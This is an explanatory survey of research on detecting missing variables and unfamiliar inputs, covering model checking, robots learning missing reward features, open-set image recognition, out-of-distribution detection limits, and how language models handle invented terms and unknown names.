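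The classical condition assumes linear relationships. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) extends it to some nonlinear models. The choice of statistical test also matters, because correlations in real data are never exactly equal. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (2022) uses a common test that assumes normally distributed data, and notes that another test avoids this assumption.

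The gene-blind model's records contain only one outcome per patient, so there is no tetrad to calculate. Someone would first have to record several effects of the variant.

### Rejecting a model without naming a rival

A predictive check doesn't require a likelihood for a catch-all hypothesis, because it uses only the predictions of the model under test. The statistician fits the model, simulates many data sets from it, and checks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) links this to falsification, the idea that science progresses by refuting theories.

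For example, a clinic could simulate a model in which 100 patients are each treated twice, with a 50% chance of recovery each time. Fewer than one simulation in 1,000 would contain 41 or more patients who recovered both times, so if the clinic observed 41, it should reject the model, even if nobody had proposed an alternative yet.

A check can also catch the error of the doctor who considered only recovery rates of 25% and 75%, and became almost certain of 75% after 55 of 100 patients recovered. A rate of 75% would normally produce between 66 and 84 recoveries, so 55 is too few. It is also too many for a rate of 25%, so the doctor can conclude that neither hypothesis is right.

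The result depends on which feature of the data one checks. The gene-blind model passes any check on the overall recovery rate but fails the check on double recoveries. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general way to choose the checks. It recommends checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the most important questions, and comparisons between groups that the model does not include. This advice helps someone who suspects which groups might matter, but a person who has never thought of genes won't compare carriers with non-carriers.

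### Robots that cannot explain what a person wants

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a check of this kind into a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Robots that learn from people often have a fixed list of features, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and infer how much weight a person gives each one. If the person cares about something that isn't on the list, a robot without this check still picks the weights that fit best.

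Bobu and colleagues' robot also infers how rational the person appears to be. It assumes that people usually choose movements with a low cost, where the cost is the weighted sum of the features:

P(movement) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

β measures how rational a person appears. Suppose a person chooses between two routes whose costs differ by 1. They choose at random if β is 0 and take the lower-cost route 95% of the time if β is 3. The robot considers many combinations of weights and β. If it has the right feature, β is high because some set of weights makes the person look rational, but if a feature is missing, β is low because the person looks erratic under every set of weights.

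In the experiments, the robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to the table. When they had to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, and when people had to keep the cup away from themselves, β was low for every set of weights.

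Two other tasks showed how the method can go wrong. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. Because a known feature happened to explain this behaviour, the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop and missed the gap in its features. The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. The most efficient movement was to lower the cup at once and then keep it just above the table, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked irrational, although all 12 together led the robot to the right weights.

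The researchers also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If its only feature is distance from the table and someone pushes mostly sideways, a much gentler downward push would have changed that distance just as much, so β is low. In tests with another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

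A final study, also with 12 people, compared this robot with one that learned from every push. When people's corrections concerned a feature the robots lacked, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted (p = 0.001), because it mostly ignored pushes it couldn't explain. It still had no way to learn what they wanted, but it avoided learning something false. When the robots had the feature, the two performed about equally well.

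### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) added that step. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach it to avoid a laptop, a person puts the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along every trace. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and returns to the correction it couldn't explain, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes.

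With up to ten traces, the method came closer to the person's true preferences than a network that learned everything from the same number of full demonstrations. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to those of experts than to chance. But the researchers had told them which features to teach, and nobody tested whether people could teach a feature they had noticed themselves.

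In this method, the robot signals only that it needs a concept, and a person supplies it. The robot's sensors also recorded the positions of its joints and the objects around it, so the network could build the new feature from existing inputs, whereas the gene-blind model has no inputs from which it could build the missing feature.

Later research has made the teaching easier. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the change. Other recent methods address ordinary uncertainty about known features. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, which suggests the demonstrations did not specify them well. The robot then asks about those features in plain language. *Asking Smarter Questions*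 (2026) has a similar aim and assumes the robot starts with a set of candidate features.

### Other causes of the same pattern

A wrong formula can produce the same excess as a missing variable. Suppose the recovery rate depends only on the dose. Half the patients get a medium dose and recover 90% of the time. A quarter get a low dose and a quarter get a high dose, and both of these groups recover 10% of the time. A model that fits a straight line to the dose will forecast 50% for everyone. If each patient is treated twice at the same dose, 41% will recover both times, compared with the 25% expected from two independent 50% chances, even though the dose is in the records. A more flexible model would remove this excess but not one due to the gene, so fitting one is a useful test when there are enough data to do it reliably.

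The two outcomes may also be linked for some other reason. A first recovery might leave a patient with partial immunity, or a clerk might copy the first result into the second record. Either would add matching pairs even if all patients started with the same chance of recovery.

Random mistakes in the records have the opposite effect. If clerks enter the wrong result 20% of the time, the recorded recovery rates become 74% for non-carriers and 26% for carriers, and the excess falls from 16 points to about 6. For the robot, noise causes a false alarm, because a clumsy person and a missing feature both lower β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. They also warn that a robot with a very flexible set of hypotheses can explain almost any single demonstration, so it needs many varied ones to detect a missing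 feature.

Even a clear result describes a group of cases rather than any one of them. A variance of 0.16 shows that chances of recovery differ widely among patients who all receive a forecast of 50%, but not whether the next patient's chance is 10% or 90%. It can still justify searching for the missing factor or attaching a warning to every forecast of 50%. If a question resembles no earlier case, there is no record of errors to examine.

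## What does a classifier detect when it rejects an unfamiliar input?

When an input resembles no earlier case, there are no past errors on similar inputs to examine, but its unfamiliarity may itself be a warning. Computer vision researchers try to use that warning in open-set recognition, which means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from classes absent from training. Their methods catch many unfamiliar objects, mostly because such objects lack features the network has learned. This can help when an answer is missing from the options, but much less when a variable is missing.

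### Why a classifier picks a known class

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class in its training data. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z₁ to z_K are the logits for K classes, then:

P(class j) = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + ... + e^(z_K))

The probabilities over the K classes always add up to 100%. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, calls this a closed-world assumption because it treats the training classes as complete. A network that has learned only cats and dogs must divide 100% between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an aeroplane.

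The simplest remedy is to reject an image when the highest probability falls below a threshold, as in selective prediction. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which a network assigns to a known class with high probability even though they look meaningless to people.

Another method sets a threshold on the highest logit instead of the highest probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 for cat and 8 for dog give cat a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0. The first pair might come from a clear photograph of a cat, and the second from something that barely resembles either animal. A threshold on the highest logit can separate these two inputs even though their probabilities are the same.

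Distance methods work one step earlier in the network. Just before it computes the logits, the network describes the image with a list of numbers, its features. The Mahalanobis method averages the features of each known class and measures how far a new image is from the nearest average:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new image's list of features, μ is the class average and Σ records how much the features vary within a class. If two features vary independently, one normally by 1 and the other by 10, a deviation of 10 counts as ten units on the first and one on the second.

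*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class. OpenMax fits a curve to the largest distances between training images and their class average, and uses the curve to judge whether a new image is too far away to belong to the class. It then moves some of the score from the leading classes to "unknown", so that the probabilities add up to 100% with "unknown" included. The probability of this catch-all class varies from image to image, but unlike the joker in a prediction set, it comes with no guarantee. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report in *COSTARR* that OpenMax was little better than a good ordinary classifier.

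### Better classifiers are better at rejecting

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Open-Set Recognition* how well an ordinary classifier can detect images from unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on some of the classes in a collection, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on all of the classes. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random image from a known class gets a higher familiarity score than a random image from a new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

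Across the standard benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95. Vaze and colleagues also tested networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. For these, the correlation was 0.88 when the new categories were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. One network did better than its accuracy predicted, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen categories. The researchers then improved an ordinary classifier with standard techniques, such as longer training and more varied distortions of the training images. When it rejected inputs whose highest logit fell below a threshold, this classifier set new records on four of six benchmarks.

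Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are also better calibrated, so their low confidence is a better sign of a new class. But calibration applies only to images from the same distribution as the training images, and that distribution doesn't include new classes. A network could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be 99% confident that every fox is a dog. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this tendency to confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones.

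Low confidence also has causes unrelated to new classes. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists ambiguous features, unreliable labels and too few similar training examples as separate threats to a classifier, alongside classes missing from the training data.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed a different explanation in 2022. Their familiarity hypothesis is that a threshold on the highest logit works mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, and hardly at all by detecting new ones.

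Suppose a network has features for fur, whiskers and pointed ears, and the logit for "cat" is twice the sum of their activations. A clear photograph of a cat activates each feature at strength 1, so its logit is 6. A photograph of a scorpion activates none of them, so its logit is 0 and the detector rejects it. The network has no feature for pincers or a sting, and a photograph of a blank wall would get the same logit.

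Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six classes from CIFAR-10. Images of those classes activated about 10 features above a strength of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about 6.

They then checked that the missing features described the object and not its background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the known objects in photographs to find which features depended on each object. Features that responded to a known object and raised its logit explained nearly all the variation in how new the other images seemed. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, these features lowered the highest logit by 6.2 compared with a typical image of that class, and all the other features together lowered it by about 1.3.

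The hypothesis also passed three tests:

- The highest logit should work better than Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features that are irrelevant to the class in question. The AUROC was 0.88 for the logit and 0.60 for the distance on CIFAR-10, and 0.73 and 0.52 on a hard ImageNet test.
- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
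- Training on extra classes should help, because the network then has more features whose absence it can detect. For ten known classes, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

After the extra training, images of new classes still activated fewer features, and Mahalanobis distance still performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. Both findings favour the familiarity hypothesis over another explanation of the third result, which is that a network with more features might also represent new objects better.

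If the hypothesis is right, the detector has a serious failure when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object. If a scorpion sits beside a cat, the cat still activates all three of its features, so the logit is still 6 and the detector accepts the image. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this prediction, and they left photographs with several objects out of the blurring experiment. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, which works only if the first step finds the scorpion.

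They compare these networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. Kittens that had seen only vertical lines while growing up chased a vertical rod but ignored a horizontal one.

### Attempts to use unfamiliar features

The logit for one class doesn't depend on many of the features that the network learned for other classes. Suppose the network in the example was also trained to recognize trucks and has a feature for wheels. That feature has no weight in the "cat" logit, so a furry toy cat on wheels scores 6, like a real cat. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed COSTARR to use the information that the logit leaves out.

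COSTARR first finds the class with the highest logit. It takes the image's features and makes a second list by multiplying each feature by its weight for that class. It joins the two lists and compares them with the average for training images of the class, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The score is:

score = highest logit (rescaled to between 0 and 1) × ½(1 + cosine)

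The wheels would lower the cosine, and therefore the score, even though they don't affect the logit. In one ImageNet class, the logit averaged 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown images that the network confidently put in the class. The two groups' average COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

The researchers tested the method on five networks trained on ImageNet. They chose each threshold in advance, using other images, and measured overall accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown images. The table gives the results for NINCO, a collection designed to exclude ImageNet's categories. PostMax, the previous best method, divides the highest logit by the overall size of the feature list.

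| Network | Highest probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR also came first with three other collections of unknown images, and its lead over PostMax ranged from 0.001 to 0.070. It may not need both lists, though. On a related measure, using Hiera-H and NINCO, COSTARR scored 0.812 with both lists, 0.809 with only the raw features and 0.807 with only the weighted features, while PostMax scored 0.784. Most of the gain there seems to come from comparing an image with its class average, with either list.

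COSTARR can use only features that the network has learned. It could detect the wheels on the toy cat because the network needed a feature for wheels to recognise trucks, but it could not detect pincers if no training class had required a feature for them.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to detect what a network fails to represent. They used a B-cos network, whose calculation for a given input reduces to a single set of weights that show which parts of the input the network responded to. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, so it is high when the network's response leaves much of the input unexplained. They added this to an ordinary distance score.

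The task was to learn one normal class and detect anything else. Adding the novelty score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were normal and wolves were the anomaly, and from 0.87 to 0.96 for birds and kangaroos. The score made no difference for aeroplanes and rockets. On three benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 40%. For photographs of manufacturing defects, the combined method reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.99 for a method designed for such defects.

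This method comes closest to detecting a missing feature, but it has a limit similar to COSTARR's. For differences such as that between a dog and a wolf, Sivaprasad and Fritz calculate the novelty score late in the network, from features that earlier layers have extracted. If those layers discard a detail, the score cannot show that the detail is unexplained.

### Unusual, uncertain and new

Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small improvements won't solve the problem. Distance methods measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. Confidence methods measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Either measure can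 be low for a new class and high for a known one.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. This task did not require separating cats from dogs, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a network's features, using labelled examples of both known and new images, to find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves. Garrepalli had used a similar test, called an oracle, in 2022. Real detectors don't have such labels, so Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining errors irreducible, meaning that no detector using those features should be able to avoid them. The term is slightly too strong, because their oracle draws only a flat boundary between the two groups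 and a curved one might do better. The errors are also specific to one trained network, and another network might learn the missing distinction.

Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues used the labels to select the best combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one collection of new images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

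Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so networks have low confidence in any one label. Confidence methods separated these images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced the same range of confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

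The figures were even higher in a language example. The model BART had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right 96% of the time. At a threshold that kept 95% of familiar examples, it also accepted over 95% of the examples from another collection, SNLI, and over 92% of those from QNLI. Accepting the SNLI examples may be harmless, because they involve the same task and the same three labels. But the task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

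### Why the usual repairs fell short

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies, including outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives examples from outside them. It improved detection on most of their benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, such as noisy ones, which the network should have classified normally.

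Adding an "other" class had a similar weakness. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. The extra class had become another known class, for things that resemble cups and skyscrapers, instead of a catch-all.

Ensembles and Bayesian models have the same weakness here as in the drug example, because disagreement shrinks with more training data. In a test with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian model became worse at detecting new images as its training set grew.

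Larger networks did better because they learned more features, but the largest one tested, trained on internet-scale image data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on a hard set of new ImageNet categories. Actual detectors did considerably worse than the oracle.

A model that estimates the probability of each input, p(x), may seem to offer a more direct test, because new inputs should be improbable. But by Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is new depends on a ratio:

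P(new | x) ∝ p(x | new) / p(x)

The numerator of the ratio is the likelihood of the input under "something new", the same quantity that nobody could supply for the catch-all in the doctor's diagnosis. Leaving it out can give the wrong answer. Suppose known and new things are equally common, and their measurements follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known things assigns the same low likelihood to −2 and 2. But −2 is about 400 times more likely to come from a known thing than from a new one, while 2 is about 7 times more likely to come from a new thing.

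### Models that take a list of names

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, let users choose the classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, converts an image and a set of text queries, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers and uses them to score how well each query matches the image. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100% across the queries. The queries are therefore a closed option set, so if the only two are cat and dog, CLIP has to classify a photo of a scorpion as one of them.

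This failure is easier to fix than the earlier ones, because the model may already represent scorpions well and need only the word "scorpion" in its list. Adding "something else" to the list is less reliable, because the model would compare the image with those words instead of checking whether all the other queries are wrong.

Some newer systems find and name objects without a list from the user. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) tested such systems on unexpected objects around a robot. Its own system, AnomNOVIC, often gave precise and correct names, such as "fine tooth comb" and "electronic voltmeter". Another, YOLOE, produced many confident false detections. A system that doesn't need the user's list can therefore give more names, but it may still give one when none of its names is right.

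### Limits on any detector

Some kinds of novelty are provably undetectable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector trained only on known classes will approach the best possible performance as its data grow, whatever the new classes are. They proved that no method can achieve this in general if known and new inputs may overlap, and that it can be impossible even if they don't. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

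Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the second result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Even if known and new inputs never overlap, and there is no limit on how much data a method can use before it stops, no method succeeds in every case, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between known and new. For example, a collection of dog photographs might contain no huskies because huskies are rare in the data source or because the source leaves them out. A detector trained on the same photographs must treat a husky the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

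Extra assumptions can make detection possible. Suppose every new input is more than some distance τ from every known one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a new input, and it will reject fewer known ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well because real data and benchmarks often have properties like this gap.

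With a missing variable, by contrast, there is no gap to detect. A detector that uses only age, weight and blood pressure has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling carriers of the gene variant from non-carriers. The carriers aren't new either, since half the patients in the training records carry the variant.

Suppose the clinic rejects the 5% of patients whose records look most unusual. Of 1,000 patients, half of whom carry the variant, it will reject about 25 carriers and 25 non-carriers, perhaps because they are very old or very heavy. The other 475 carriers will pass. Patients who will die of an allergic reaction may also look ordinary when they arrive. A detector can reject a picture of a scorpion because the scorpion is in the picture, but nothing in these patients' records shows the variant or the allergy.

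## Do language models notice terms they have never met?

A language model can encounter a term it has never seen, much as an image classifier can encounter a scorpion without having been trained on any. The unfamiliar term in the prompt gives the model something to notice. Tests with invented terms show that models often notice them but explain them anyway as if they were real. A question can also depend on a concept the model lacks without containing any unfamiliar word.

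### Inventing 62,411 terms and names

A fair test needs terms that no model can have seen. In 2023 Genglin Liu and colleagues released UnknownBench, which includes questions about non-existent concepts. They found that most models of the time did not consistently refuse these questions or express doubt. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger set of invented terms by recombining pieces of real terms and names from 17 collections.

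To invent technical terms, the researchers cut words apart at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words in a real term, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other results include "levamisole dermatitis" and the legal term "contempt bonis". To invent names of events, places and creative works, they attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern. For example, they added "Intelligent Human" to "Methods in", which is common in conference names, to make "Methods in Intelligent Human".

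This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents for training language models, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They also removed some of the names so that no pattern occurred too often, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

A term missing from the Dolma corpus might still exist. The researchers had a model with web search check a sample of 2,260 items. It flagged 4.6% as real, but removing those barely changed the results. Two people who compared invented items with rare real ones saw no significant difference between the terms, but found the invented names less specific.

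Some prompts ask whether a term exists, while others assume it does and ask for its meaning, date or place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained, which could mean doubting the term, asking for context or suggesting a misspelling. Its judgments agreed with those of four people about as well as the people agreed with each other. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that did not abstain.

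### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six on the full benchmark and the rest on smaller sets. The table gives some of these models' hallucination rates on 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
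| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash treated a term as real only 6% of the time when asked whether it exists, but 42% of the time when asked what it means. So for roughly a third of the terms, Gemini could tell that something was wrong but didn't use that information unless the question raised the issue. Asking whether a term exists helps in the same way as reminding a model to consider genes when it has forgotten to.

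The figure for meaning probably overstates how much the models made up. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never heard of "levamisole dermatitis" could reasonably guess that it means a skin reaction to the drug. The judge would count that guess as a hallucination unless it came with a warning. Nobody can work out a date from the parts of a term, and most of the models abstained more often when the prompt asked for one. Jung and Gonen similarly suggest that questions about a term's meaning, uses or related concepts leave more room for plausible answers.

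Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B explained invented terms about twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B, although the two come from different releases.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering did well on questions about existence and badly on everything else. More reasoning seemed to help, since GPT-OSS's rate for dates fell from 55% on the low reasoning setting to 31% on the medium one. But on the medium setting, it reached the length limit before finishing about half of its replies about dates. The researchers counted only finished replies, so the improvement may partly reflect which questions the model finished answering.

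Specialist training also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47% of prompts about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original. But BioMistral did worse than the general model it came from, at 76% compared with 67%. The legal model SaulLM did much worse on legal terms, at 90% compared with 64%.

### Declining on real terms too

A model that abstained on every term would have a hallucination rate of zero, so Jung and Gonen also asked the same questions about common real terms and names. A model should be able to answer most of these questions. Many models abstained far more often on invented terms than on real ones, so they distinguished the two to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest hallucination rates among the six main models. But they also tended to abstain more on real terms, so their low rates may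 come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

An abstention can also contain a fabrication. The researchers read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims in 11 of them. For example, when asked about a non-existent "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

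### Why invented terms resemble rare ones

Jung and Gonen also compared invented items with rare real ones, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma. They calculated how often each of eight models abstained, separately for terms and names and for each of the four basic types of question. This gave 64 pairs of abstention rates for invented and rare items, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between the rates for invented and common items was only 0.31.

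The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare items, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting another term. With common items, they more often accepted that the item existed and said the question didn't apply to it.

A likely reason is that a model learns about a term from the passages that contain it. If only a handful of passages among billions of documents mention a term, the model may learn little more about it than about a term that never occurred. Either way, the term is a plausible combination of familiar pieces, and the model has learned few facts about it. This makes invented terms useful for testing, because researchers can produce thousands of them without finding out what each rare term means.

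The correlation is about how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong. Explaining an invented term as if it were real is always a mistake, but an explanation of a rare real term may be right. So a model could abstain equally often on both and still know something about the rare terms.

The comparison provides even less evidence about missing concepts. An invented term has no concept behind it for the model to lack. A rare real term may stand for a concept the model lacks, or it may be an uncommon name for one it has learned well. Replying that the term is unfamiliar is appropriate in all three cases, but the model lacks a concept in only one of them, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can distinguish them.

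### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signal behind such replies. They prompted two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

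They then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best features made this distinction for all four kinds of names. One feature for unknown names responds to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It also responds to "Turquoise Submarine" as the title of a Beatles song, so it can detect an unfamiliar combination of ordinary words.

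These features affect what the model does. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model declined to answer almost every question. When they blocked that feature, it declined far less often than normal. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it normally declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

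Part of the mechanism involves attention, which a network uses to move information from one place in the text to another. Before the model answers, some of its components attend to the name and retrieve facts about it. They attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature for unknown names reduces their attention even to a famous name, so less information about that name reaches the answer.

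Ferrando and colleagues warn that this ability may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't necessarily imply other kinds of self-knowledge. Their definition of "unknown" covers both people the model has never come across and people whose facts it can't recall. The signal doesn't guarantee an honest answer either, since the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

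### A refusal that familiarity switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unknown to the model, which apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

The model appears to decline by default. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, and a name in the question activates "unknown name" features that add to the effect. A familiar name suppresses both groups. In a question about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model output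 a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

This default resembles the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that image classifiers reject an input when too few of the features they have learned are present. It also explains how a model can invent an answer about something it recognises. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, even though the model didn't know the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

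The same mechanism might explain why models describe so many invented terms. "Levamisole" and "dermatitis" are both real medical words, and may be familiar enough to weaken the default refusal. Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated slightly more about invented terms that looked more plausible or were closer to real ones. This fits the explanation, but the correlations were only about 0.2, and they did not look inside the models.

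The known circuit also explains only part of this behavior. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

The Karpathy example suggests that inventions based on real associations should be hard to detect from a model's internal states, and Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* When a hallucination draws on what a model associates with the subject, the model's internal states largely overlap with those behind correct answers, and standard detection methods fail. Hallucinations without such associations produce distinctive internal states that a detector can find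 reliably. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

### Signals that models do not act on

Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than an unknown name. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using a model's internal activity. The probes succeeded even though the models confidently answered questions that had no answer.

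Lavi, Milo and Geva, in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), took the difference between a model's average internal activity on answerable and unanswerable questions. Pushing the model's activity in the "unanswerable" direction made it abstain, so the distinction affects the model's answers and isn't just something an outside observer can extract.

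*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap for mathematics and programming problems that have no valid answer, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' internal states contain a signal that these problems are invalid, but it overlaps little with the signal that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening the invalidity signal makes a model more likely to respond to the problem as invalid, and weakening it makes this less likely. The two signals are already separate at the end of initial training, before a model learns to act as an assistant.

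A model could say something less specific instead of refusing. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation try to be as informative as required while asserting only what they know. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) apply this to names in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*. Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still truthfully say "in his home country", which the researchers call a Gricean retreat.

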